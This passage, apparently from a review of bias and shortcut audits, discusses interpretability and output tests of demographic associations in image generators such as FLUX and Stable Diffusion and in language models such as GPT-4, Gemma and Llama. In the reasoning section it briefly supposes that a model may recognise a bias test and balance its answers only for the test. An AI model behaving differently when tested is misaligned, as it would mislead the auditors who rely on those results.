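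Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated pictures from "a photo of a person" with Stable Diffusion 1.5, labelled them afterwards, and trained a linear probe on each layer. Gender was easier to read after self-attention layers, where different parts of the picture exchange information, than after cross-attention layers, where the picture takes in information from the prompt. Changing the activity after self-attention also reduced the gender discrepancy more, to 0.085 compared with 0.365 after cross-attention, and the method did not need an autoencoder.

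Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the starting noise determines a person's gender when the prompt doesn't specify it. Self-attention then makes parts of the picture, such as the hairstyle and lipstick, match each other. This explanation is plausible for the prompt "a person", but it doesn't explain why "a surgeon" would produce more men from the same noise, so the prompt must also have an effect at some stage.

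A probe could also distinguish activity from the general prompt and activity from "a photo of a man" 62% of the time, or 71% for "a photo of a woman", where guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that default choices and explicit requests use different mechanisms. But some difference is to be expected because the prompts contain different words. Directions learned from pictures made with either kind of prompt also worked about equally well for changing gender.

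### Tracing features in transformer models

Many newer image generators replace the U-Net with a transformer, which has no bottleneck to examine. Text and picture pass through the same stack of layers and influence each other along the way. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to FLUX.1, one of these models, and gave examples of successful changes. But *DreamReader* (2026) describes existing methods for diffusion models as fragmented and tied to specific architectures.

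In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that matter most in FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They ran pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race, using the same starting noise for both. Then they copied one layer's activity from the second run into the first and measured how close the resulting picture came to the second run's picture. In FLUX.1 dev, the effect peaked at four of the 57 layers. But the measure compares whole pictures, so a layer that sets the pose or layout could score well without carrying much information about gender.

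They next learned directions for those layers and added them early in generation. Their fairness score runs from 0, when every picture shows the same group, to 1, when groups appear equally often, so higher is fairer, the reverse of the fairness discrepancy. In FLUX.1 dev, the score for gender rose from 0.08 to 0.60, or from a split of about 96/4 to about 70/30. In Stable Diffusion 3, it rose from 0.11 to 0.60. Using randomly chosen layers in Stable Diffusion 3 still raised it to 0.43, so control over gender is not confined to the layers the search picked out.

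Chen and colleagues also collected some evidence that occupation words activate demographic attributes. They gave Stable Diffusion 3 a neutral occupation prompt, the same prompt with the stereotyped attribute, and the same prompt with the opposite attribute. The text activity for the neutral prompt soon became more similar to the text activity for the stereotyped prompt. They attribute this drift to feedback from the emerging picture. Such feedback exists, since changing only the picture's activity shifted the text activity. But the words of the prompt also influence each other in these layers, which could explain part of the drift. Blocking the picture's influence on the text would show how much of the drift remains without feedback.

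The most complete evidence so far concerns colours. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced how features affect one another in FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of the model that they ran with four denoising steps. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer component's output from its input. This makes it possible to calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one:

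contribution = activity of the earlier feature × effect of one unit of it on the later feature

The calculation holds the model's attention pattern fixed, so it shows what passed between the text and the picture but not why the model attended to those words.

When asked for a white stop sign, the model usually drew a red one. Mazur and colleagues found a feature that was active on red regions of any object. Features active on the words "stop sign" increased its activation more than features for "white" reduced it. Suppressing the red feature alone produced the requested colour in only a minority of pictures. Suppressing it together with three of the text features that increased its activation produced the requested colour in 26 to 30 of 30 pictures for this prompt and for two others, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate. The model could already draw the requested colours even when the prompt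 failed to produce them, as with the small blue circles in the planted-correlation experiments.

Part of that success could have come simply from suppressing more features. The researchers therefore compared several ways of choosing the three extra features, using eight prompts with 30 pictures each. A person labelled the pictures without knowing which method was used for each one.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
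|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red feature and the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red feature and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three traced sources | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows isn't statistically significant, so the main advantage of tracing was that it destroyed fewer objects. The results are still good evidence of an internal tie between the object and its colour, because the red feature tracks the colour, suppressing that feature changes the colour, and the object's name feeds into the feature. A more direct test of the name's role would be to suppress only the "stop sign" features and measure how much the red feature's activation falls.

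In similar tests on FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, judged by an AI model, the method corrected 82% and 66% of the pictures that had shown the default colour. None of these studies traced a path from an occupation to a gender in the same way. The method also applies only to layers that keep text and picture in separate streams. *RT-Lynx* (2026) describes Qwen-Image as having this design, but Z-Image as combining everything into a single stream, so an auditor would have to extend the method before using it on Z-Image.

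### Missing features and damaged pictures

DiffLens needs a classifier for the attribute before it can score any features, so it can't discover an association that nobody thought to look for. It is also limited to the classifier's categories, which in this case are two genders and four racial groups. If most men in the classifier's training pictures have short hair, the classifier may also rely partly on hair to predict gender. The latent direction method doesn't require a classifier, but someone still has to name the attribute in a prompt.

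The autoencoder needs no labels, so an auditor could instead look through the features that are active for "a programmer" and perhaps find one for glasses. This takes a lot of work. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and traced about 150 of them to find their case studies. To guard against reading too much into a lucky find, they ran ten experiments that tested their ideas on new prompts, with labellers who didn't know which pictures the researchers had changed.

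Features also don't always match the concepts people use. Mazur and colleagues traced a "watercolour" feature to five others, including ones for pastel colours, haze and steam. In DiffLens, a "side pose" feature influenced both age and gender. An auditor who suppresses only one part of a divided concept may wrongly conclude that there is no tie, and one who suppresses a mixed feature may blame the wrong attribute. Shi and colleagues note that their features' directions are nearly perpendicular (average cosine similarity 0.04), but perpendicular directions can each still mix several concepts.

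Changing groups of features and checking what else changes in the picture helps with both problems. Mazur and colleagues compared two features for reflections this way. When changing the earlier feature made the reflection fade or disappear, the water or other reflective surface remained in 38 of 44 pictures. For the later feature, it remained in only 18 of 48.

Both kinds of network lose information too. When Mazur and colleagues traced features in the image stream, earlier features accounted for 46% of the input they were trying to explain, and error terms for another 30%. DiffLens limits this loss by adding only the edit's change to the original activity, which preserves whatever the autoencoder missed. Raising k from 32 to 128 made its rebuilt pictures more accurate but slightly worsened the gender discrepancy, from 0.002 to 0.008.

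This protects the picture, but it doesn't help the auditor find a feature that the autoencoder never learned. Failing to find a tie is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The timing of the intervention can also hide an effect. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two of the four denoising steps removed the cat from 72% of pictures, but suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

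Large changes raise a more serious doubt, because they can push the model into a state it would never enter on its own. In the colour experiments, Mazur and colleagues multiplied the features by −80, although a feature's natural activity is never below zero. If a change this large ruins the whole picture, the loss of the red is weak evidence about what normally produces the red. For "a blue strawberry on a white plate", suppressing the traced features destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures. In another experiment, changing the "left" and "right" features at a strength of 10 moved an object across the picture in 85% of cases, but at a strength of 30, 59 of 80 pictures were unrecognisable.

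Chen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by rescaling the changed activity to its original length:

h_new = (‖h‖ / ‖h + αc‖) × (h + αc)

Here c is the learned direction and α is the strength. Rescaling keeps the activity from becoming unusually large, but the rescaled activity can still point in a direction the model never produces. At high strength, the method made pictures worse and, for gender and race combined, less balanced. Holding a feature at a level recorded from another prompt is safer, because the model has produced that level itself.

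Auditors should also change unrelated features by the same amount to check that the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model. In the reflection experiment, Mazur and colleagues suppressed two features that tracing had ranked as unimportant, and all 85 pictures stayed the same.

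## Associations in language models, in outputs and inside

Auditors can test language models in the same two ways, by counting what they write or by changing their internal activity. Short written answers are easier to count than pictures, which someone has to label first. But developers train chat models to avoid openly prejudiced answers, so asking one directly about a stereotype reveals little about what it learned from its original training text.

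### Sorting words between two names

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with GPT-4, which looked almost unbiased on standard tests. For example, when a question about two people lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. The researchers then tested it indirectly. One prompt listed words such as "wedding", "office", "parents" and "salary" in random order, and the model had to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each.

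The idea comes from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes earlier adaptations of the test for language models, which compared the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model and treated two words as associated if their lists were similar. Outsiders can't compare these lists in most commercial models, but they can ask any of these models to sort words.

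The score for Julia and Ben is:

score = J(home) / J(all) + B(work) / B(all) − 1

J(home) is the number of home words that the model gave to Julia, and J(all) is the total number of words it gave to her. The B terms are the corresponding counts for Ben. The score is 1 if every word follows the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern and −1 if every word goes against it. In one test with school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of the seven humanities and two of the seven sciences, and "boy" after the rest, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

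Bai and colleagues tested eight models, all since superseded, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found significant associations for 19, the exceptions being those about Asian and Hispanic names. For sexual orientation, the association favoured gay people. Larger models tended to have higher association scores.

The strongest associations concerned race. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones. Some of this may come from the other meanings of "white" and "black", since English also uses "black" to describe moods and markets. The association was weaker when the prompt used names of African origin, which fits this explanation.

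### From word lists to decisions

Bai and colleagues also tested decisions, since a sorted word list does no harm by itself. In one prompt, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggests who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The score is the share of decisions that go against the marginalised group, so 50% means no bias. The models again showed significant biases on 19 topics, but they were weaker than in the word test. GPT-4 tended to recommend people with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs and people with white names for higher-status ones. The models refused 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word lists.

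An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), also asked GPT-4 about one person at a time and found much less bias. GPT-4 agreed that female students should study science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. So a user who asks about a single student would see little of the preference that appears when the model has to divide two subjects between a man and a woman.

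Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both tasks in a single prompt to find out whether the word scores predict decisions. Each one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by about 2.7. If the odds were even at a score of 0, GPT-4 would decide against the group 73% of the time at a score of 1. But GPT-4 may have given Julia the wedding workshop partly because it had already written "Julia" after "wedding". Giving the tasks in separate conversations would remove this influence.

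None of these decisions is wrong by itself, because either person could lead either workshop. The consistent preference is a default association, and it counts as a fault only against a reference such as equal treatment, which few people would object to for hiring. The test is harder to interpret because the model also writes the profiles. If it has already given Ben a career in management, choosing him for the management workshop follows from the profile, and the stereotype entered when the model wrote that profile.

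Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, included a task closer to a decision with a right answer. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. In the word test, the models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", which describes people whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. The models then had to give a medical appointment to either a transgender or a cisgender patient. Each pair appeared in both orders, so that any tendency to pick the patient listed first would cancel out.

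The OpenAI and Google models gave the transgender patient more appointments for mental health care and for tests for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Most models gave the cisgender patient more gynaecology and prostate appointments. When the prompt gives only demographic details, a model may be relying on how common each need is in the population. Hirsch and colleagues object that this is a poor way to decide between two individuals, because a transgender man may need a gynaecologist as much as a cisgender woman does.

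They then added symptoms that a doctor had rated as equally urgent for both patients. The preferences shrank but didn't disappear. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the patient's identity still affects the choice even though the prompt now contains the medical information that should decide it. But the prompt doesn't dictate which patient to choose, so the error shows only over many pairs, where the choices should split evenly.

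### Letting the model reason first

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test with and without these steps. They used 15 of the original stereotypes and ran each test 50 times.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
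|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The first row compares two different models, so the drop may not be due to reasoning alone. The Claude result isolates the effect of reasoning better because Apsel and Jones turned reasoning on and off in the same model. They did the same with Gemini, whose score hardly changed. Llama had no such setting, so they told it to think step by step.

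Reasoning had the largest effect on well-known stereotypes, such as those linking race with guilt and gender with careers, and almost no effect on words for skin tone and weight. Apsel and Jones point out that words such as "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people, so a model may not treat them as being about race.

In a second experiment, they tested associations that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" is a neutral word, but people often use it with bad things such as damage and illness, while "restore" tends to appear with good things such as health. When asked directly, the models rated both kinds of word about equally. In the indirect test, the models tended to pair words like "restore" with positive words and words like "cause" with negative ones. Reasoning didn't significantly change this in any model.

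So reasoning doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it brings in values that developers trained into the models, and that these values cover race and gender but not the words that usually appear with "cause". When reasoning, a model might also identify the word list as a test of bias and balance its answers only for the test. Apsel and Jones propose reading the models' reasoning to find where the answers change. In the meantime, an auditor should report whether reasoning was on, just as they should report an image generator's guidance scale.

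### What a word test measures

Psychologists disagree about what the original test shows. Apsel and Jones describe an older view, that it reveals a person's unconscious attitudes, and a newer one, that it reflects which things the person has often encountered together. The newer view fits language models better because they learn from which words occur together, and it doesn't require assuming that they have attitudes. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing people's scores with models' scores, since the test for people measures reaction times and the test for models counts answers.

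Scores from the word test probably exaggerate how strong the associations are. The model has to choose one of two names, and it may well treat the task as sorting the words into two groups. Once it has separated the home words from the work words, a slight preference is enough for it to assign all the home words to Julia. The model's probabilities, where a developer makes them available, would show whether "Julia" had a 55% chance or a 99% chance. Repeating the test with two women's names would also show how much the model sorts words into groups when the names don't differ in gender.

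It's also unclear what score a good model should get. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a score of zero, because a model that simply couldn't detect stereotypes might also get zero. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, argues that such associations are unsurprising in a model that learned from a vast amount of text. She would want to keep some of them, such as a stronger association of yoga with women than with men, because she expects that more women do it.

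Hullman also points out that researchers have no agreed way to say how large an effect is. The answer depends on whether they measure variation between prompts, between training runs or between models, so it's fairly easy to find a comparison that makes the effect look large. She suggests focusing on tasks that people are likely to give the models, such as ranking job applications, and comparing the results with what human recruiters do. That seems right, because a word test is an easy way to find default associations that deserve a closer look, but it can't show that any of them leads to a wrong answer.

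### When a sentence pattern stands for a topic

A clearer example of a shortcut, unrelated to social groups, is guessing a sentence's topic from its grammatical pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models do this. They define a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most questions with a certain pattern in the training data are about geography, a model may learn to give a geographical answer whenever it sees that pattern.

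Their main example is the question "Where is Paris located?", which a model correctly answers with "France". It gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but makes no sense. They test for this with five versions of each prompt.

| Version | Example | Pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Original | Original |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Same | Same |
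| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Same | Different |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Same | None |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Different | Same |

Shaib and colleagues then introduced the correlation themselves by further training three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. For example, a place and its country always appeared in the pattern of "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They kept the wording vague so that a word like "located" couldn't reveal the topic.

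In the test, the models had to complete facts written either in the usual pattern for their topic or in another topic's pattern, such as a place and its country in the pattern for musical genres. The table gives the share of correct answers for the smallest model (1 billion weights) and the largest (13 billion).

| Version | 1B, usual pattern | 1B, other topic's pattern | 13B, usual pattern | 13B, other topic's pattern |
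|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The largest model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when a fact appeared in another topic's pattern. Larger models did better on paraphrases, but their size didn't prevent the drop when the pattern changed. The models had learned to associate patterns with topics, and this association fits the working definition of a shortcut because it led to answers that the experimenters counted as wrong.

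The vague wording weakens the result a little, because a sentence saying that Paris has a relationship with something doesn't specify that the answer should be a country. The pattern was one of the few clues to which relationship the sentence meant, so a model that had seen it only with genres could reasonably answer with a genre. The antonym version is more convincing. The largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time after the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, so its answers can't have depended much on what the sentence meant.

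The disfluent version, which put random words in the usual pattern, gave a different result from the Paris example. The largest model gave the original answer only 13% of the time. The pattern therefore seldom triggered the shortcut unless the sentence also looked fairly normal.

### Testing the pattern shortcut in released models

Nobody outside the company that released a model knows which patterns appeared with which topics in its training data, so Shaib and colleagues inferred the pairings from the model's answers. They took examples from FlanV2, a collection of training tasks with fixed instruction templates, and tried each example with every template. They counted a template as belonging to the example's topic if the model answered correctly, and to another topic if it didn't. They then tested the other four versions of each template.

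When asked to label short messages as positive, negative or neutral, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 on synonym versions of its own templates and 0.48 on synonym versions of the other templates. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, GPT-4o mini scored 1.00 and 0.44, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

Some of this drop would occur even if pattern and topic were unrelated. The second group contains templates the model had already failed on, and a model that fails on one wording will often fail on a close synonym too. Choosing the groups from one set of examples and testing them on another would be fairer. The samples may also have been very small, because Llama's scores on its own templates for this task (0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50) are all multiples of one sixth.

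The scores also don't match the expected profile very well. According to Shaib and colleagues, a model that relies on sentence patterns should do well on its own templates even when the words are antonyms or nonsense. OLMo scored only 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with nonsense. The high scores on synonyms and low scores on broken sentences are closer to what they expect from a different shortcut, using particular words to identify the topic. OLMo is also the only one of these models known to have trained on the two datasets, so Shaib and colleagues describe their results for GPT-4o and Llama as speculative. The evidence from released models is therefore much weaker than the evidence from the planted data.

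### Has the model just memorised the pair?

The Paris example has a simpler explanation. "Paris" and "France" occur together so often that a model might answer "France" to almost any short question containing "Paris", whatever its grammar. The single nonsense question can't rule this out.

Changing the pattern can show whether a model has memorised the pair or relies on the pattern. If it has memorised the pair, it should give the same answer in every version and with every topic's pattern. If it relies on the pattern, it should answer well with the usual pattern and much worse with another topic's. The planted data clearly fit reliance on the pattern, since the largest model lost more than half of its correct answers when only the pattern changed. Memorised pairs may still explain some of the answers that remained correct.

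Shaib and colleagues think memorisation explains one of Llama 4 Maverick's results. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model scored 0.84 on synonym versions of the task's own templates and 0.81 on synonym versions of other templates. Its scores on nonsense versions were also close, at 0.60 and 0.56. A simpler explanation may be that the nonsense replaces only the instruction, so a capable model could often work out the task from the two sentences that follow. Testing the model on newly written sentences would distinguish this from memorisation.

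### Neurons that respond to race and ethnicity

Output tests show which associations affect a model's answers but not how. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) searched three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) for the parts that respond to race and ethnicity. They used machine-generated, often toxic statements about minority groups and sentences from real clinical notes. Some notes named the patient's race, while others contained only indirect cues, such as a request for a Spanish interpreter.

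They first trained linear probes to identify the group from each model's final layer. The probes were right 90% to 94% of the time when the clinical notes mentioned the group directly, and 76% to 82% of the time when the cues were indirect.

The next step was to find individual neurons. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to the model's running activity, in proportion to how active it is. Hu and colleagues compared v with the probe's direction for a group, w:

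match = (w · v) / (‖w‖ × ‖v‖)

A match of 1 means the neuron pushes the activity exactly in the group's direction, and 0 means it has no effect in that direction. They took the 20 best matches from the last four layers, converted each neuron's v into the words it makes more likely, and kept only the neurons whose words clearly related to the group.

The neurons for each group corresponded to narrower ideas. In Llama, one neuron for Asian people promoted Chinese place names and another promoted Chinese surnames. Several neurons for Black people promoted words about slavery, and in all three models some neurons for Native Americans promoted words about colonialism.

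The probes had also learned a correlation from the notes. When trained on indirect cues, the direction for white patients pointed towards words such as "Russian" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language among white patients in that dataset. An auditor would therefore be wrong to treat this direction as the model's general representation of white people.

Hu and colleagues then had the models infer each patient's race from the indirect cues, choosing from white, Black or Asian. Llama made 413 errors. In 395 of them it labelled a white patient as Asian, which it did for about 74% of the 537 white patients. Qwen made 36 errors, mostly of the same kind. Mistral made 21, and in 16 of these it labelled a white patient as Black.

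The notes recorded each patient's race, so these answers can be checked for errors, unlike the lists of words for Julia and Ben. But a patient's language is a poor guide to race, and the prompt offered no option for unclear cases. The template also put "Asian" last in the list of options. If Llama tends to pick the last option when it's uncertain, that could explain many of its errors without any association between Russian speakers and Asia. Shuffling the options would be an easy way to test this.

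### What happened when the neurons changed

To test whether the neurons caused the errors, Hu and colleagues reversed the neurons' effect for patients whom the models had misclassified. They multiplied positive activity by −5 and negative activity by 5, so that each neuron pushed strongly away from its group.

Changing the neurons found with direct mentions eliminated the original wrong label in all three models. Qwen then gave the correct answer every time, Llama about 80% of the time and Mistral 75%. The most common error had occurred only 27 times in Qwen and 16 times in Mistral, so the figures for those two models are based on few cases. Changing the neurons found with indirect cues had less effect.

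The neurons influence the answer, but as with the gender features in image generators, this doesn't show that they caused the mistake. Suppressing neurons that promote the word "Asian" might also stop a model from correctly identifying Asian patients. Repeating the suppression on patients the models had classified correctly would show how much useful knowledge it removes.

The neurons' ordinary activity also doesn't explain which patients the models got wrong. In Qwen, the direct neurons for Asian people had an average activity of 6.04 for white patients it classified correctly and 5.85 for white patients it labelled as Asian. In Llama, the indirect neurons were more active than the direct ones but had less influence on the answer. High activity was also a poor guide to influence in the face generator that Shi and colleagues studied.

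When Hu and colleagues made the changes stronger by raising the multiplier to 20, Qwen failed to give a valid answer in 63% of cases. The models' invalid answers included "Russian" and "Yellow", neither of which was an option. The researchers identified parts of the models that can change a racial label, but they haven't traced a path from a cue such as a Russian interpreter to the wrong answer, so they can't show that the errors come from a shortcut.

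### Removing a stereotype while keeping recognition

A model may need to know that Ming is often a Chinese name without assuming anything about Ming's job. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether this knowledge can be separated from such assumptions in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. Their prompts, modelled on the word test, had the model assign a race or gender to eight names or eight professions at a time.

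The names have reasonably clear answers, so Shan and Mueller measured accuracy. Gemma matched the expected gender for 87.3% of names and the expected race for 94.9%. The professions have no correct race or gender. For these, they measured how far the answers were from equal shares:

KL = Σ p(c) × log(p(c) / r(c))

Here p(c) is the share of answers in category c, and r(c) is that category's share in the reference distribution. The score is 0 when the two distributions match. The unit is probably bits, because some of the race scores are too high for natural logarithms. In bits, a profession that always gets the same gender scores 1.

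They used sparse autoencoders to divide the model's activity into features and chose the 100 most important in each layer. They chose these either by attribution, which estimates how much each feature affects the answer, or by correlation, which identifies features that are active when a particular group is present. They then set the chosen features to zero and repeated the tests.

| Features removed | Name accuracy | Bias score for professions |
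|---|---|---|
| None, gender | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender of names, by attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| None, race | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race of names, by attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race of names, by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race of professions, by correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |

The best result was for race, where removing features chosen by attribution cut the bias score by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by only two percentage points. Removing features chosen by correlation made the bias worse and, in one case, also damaged recognition. It seems that features that respond to a group don't necessarily produce the stereotype.

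The gender result is small. The score fell by 6%, which would be a change from about 94/6 to 93/7 if every profession had the same gender split. But most professions didn't change at all. Nearly the whole drop in the average over 41 professions came from cooks, CEOs and supervisors, whose scores fell by 0.54 to 0.59 each.

The bias score for race also changed unevenly, falling by more than 1 for engineers, sheriffs and cashiers but rising for janitors, carpenters and counsellors. These scores all measure default associations, because the prompt makes the model choose a race for "engineer" without indicating the person's race.

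### Side effects

Shan and Mueller also looked at the level of education the model assigned to each profession. They compared its answers with US labour statistics instead of equal shares, because some differences in education between professions are real. Removing features by attribution raised the bias score by 75.5%. The model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost everything, including all teachers, a quarter of whom it had previously given a master's degree.

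Removing features by correlation improved the same average score, lowering it by 30.7%, but the model also seems to have lost some correct knowledge. US lawyers normally need a professional doctorate in law. Before the change, the model gave every lawyer a doctoral degree. Afterwards, it gave 43% of them a doctoral degree and the rest a bachelor's or master's degree.

The changes also affected how well the model wrote. Shan and Mueller measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a second language model. Removing features selected by attribution raised perplexity by about 30% on average. Removing the features that link gender with professions raised it by 70.5%, which suggests that those features also serve other functions. The increase was only 3.4% for the features that link race with names.

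Even the successful result for race depended on the answer format. In the main tests, the model wrote the label after each word, as in "engineer – Asian". When it had to write the label first, every method of removing race features reduced accuracy on names and increased the bias for professions. This seriously weakens the claim that the stereotype and the recognition are separate inside the model, because they may be separate for one kind of prompt and closely connected for another.

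It's also unclear what the removed features represent. Those that Shan and Mueller interpreted were active on dates, technical terms and computer code, with no obvious link to race or gender. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to particular groups. Alternatively, these features may help with many tasks, and removing them may disturb the model in a way that happens to make its answers more varied. Removing equally active features at random would help tell these explanations apart.

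### A test with a correct answer

Shan and Mueller's best evidence of a shortcut comes from Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic called the customer because she had finished the repair", the pronoun must refer to the mechanic, but a model that associates mechanics with men may choose the customer. The set includes 240 difficult sentences in which the pronoun's gender differs from that of most people in the occupation.

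Gemma got 78.5% of all the sentences right, but only 69.6% of the difficult ones, which went against the stereotype. After the researchers removed the attribution features for gender and professions, it got 81.4% of all the sentences and 79.6% of the difficult ones right. That is about 21 more correct answers overall and 24 more on the difficult sentences, so all of the improvement came from the difficult sentences, and the model did slightly worse on the rest.

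This is close to binding, because the sentence determines the correct answer and the occupation's usual gender overrides it in some cases. The intervention also connects the errors to the model's internal activity, which the word tests can't do. But the other three ways of choosing features worked almost as well, with 78.3% to 78.9% on the difficult sentences. One used only features selected by both attribution and correlation, and another excluded those features. If such different sets of features give nearly the same improvement, the stereotype may be spread widely through the model, or the benefit may come partly from disturbing the model. A comparison with randomly chosen features is needed here too.

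## Where output audits and internal audits agree and disagree

To compare output and internal audits fairly, researchers have to apply both to the same model or build a model whose shortcut they already know. Few studies do either, and most of those few examine language models or classifiers built on them.

### Bias in word vectors and bias in use

The oldest comparisons use word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, measured bias in the embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word w, a set of male words A and a set of female words B, it calculates:

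s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

The test adds up s for a set of career words, subtracts the total for a set of family words, and divides by the standard deviation. A high score means the career words are closer to the male words than the family words are.

The researchers then trained systems on the same embeddings to work out whom a pronoun refers to and to detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. They measured the systems' bias as the performance gap between groups. They made the embeddings more or less biased by either removing sentences from the training text or moving the word vectors after training.

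The internal and output measures of bias seldom rose and fell together. On the pronoun task, they had a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings but no significant correlation for fastText embeddings. For gender bias in Spanish hate speech, no condition gave a positive correlation. In English hate speech, one of the two performance gaps rose with WEAT, the internal measure, when the researchers moved the vectors, but fell as WEAT rose when they removed sentences.

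The two tests disagree partly because they often measure different things. WEAT and the pronoun task both use career words, which is probably why they agreed best. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT word lists taken from the tasks themselves. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. On the pronoun task, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still had a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

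Internal and output audits can also agree because they use the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with several output measures when all of them used one dataset. When the internal measure used a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025).

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found another reason to distrust such correlations. They further trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to identify people's occupations from their biographies. Before this training, they measured how strongly the model's word probabilities linked each occupation with "she" or "he". Afterwards, they measured how much more often it identified each occupation correctly for one gender than the other. The correlation between the two measures was 0.43.

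But changing the model's internal associations beforehand made almost no difference. After the researchers removed gender directions from its embeddings, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a man's biography as from a woman's. The gaps were much the same when they started from random weights, with no earlier training. The biographies explained most of the bias, so the original correlation probably arose because both sets of training text contained the same stereotypes. Balancing the number of men and women in each occupation didn't remove the gaps either, perhaps because it left the wording of the biographies unchanged.

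People now mostly use language models by prompting them, without further training. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the overall evidence as mixed, with stronger links under prompting. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest correlations, at least 0.94 for gender and occupation. But its "intrinsic" measure was the model's choice of next words on the same sentences later used as prompts, so the paper compared two output measures of nearly the same task. Bias can also weaken even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% under prompting, although the same occupations still leaned the same way.

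Two output tests can also disagree. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) asked eight recent models to estimate, from Chilean surnames alone, how likely people were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. The models then scored applicants whose profiles differed only in the name. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated people with elite surnames 62 percentage points more likely to have high status than people with common surnames, but scored the two groups of applicants almost identically. Across the models, the correlation between the two tests' results was 0.20, but eight models are too few to distinguish this from zero or from a moderate correlation. The profiles also contained relevant qualifications, which may have reduced the surnames' influence on the scores.

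When a score for a model's representations correlates only weakly with the model's decisions, an auditor can't use the score as a substitute for testing what the model does. The weak correlation doesn't show that internal audits fail, because the score and the decisions may concern different words, data or tasks.

### When "black" stops meaning a race

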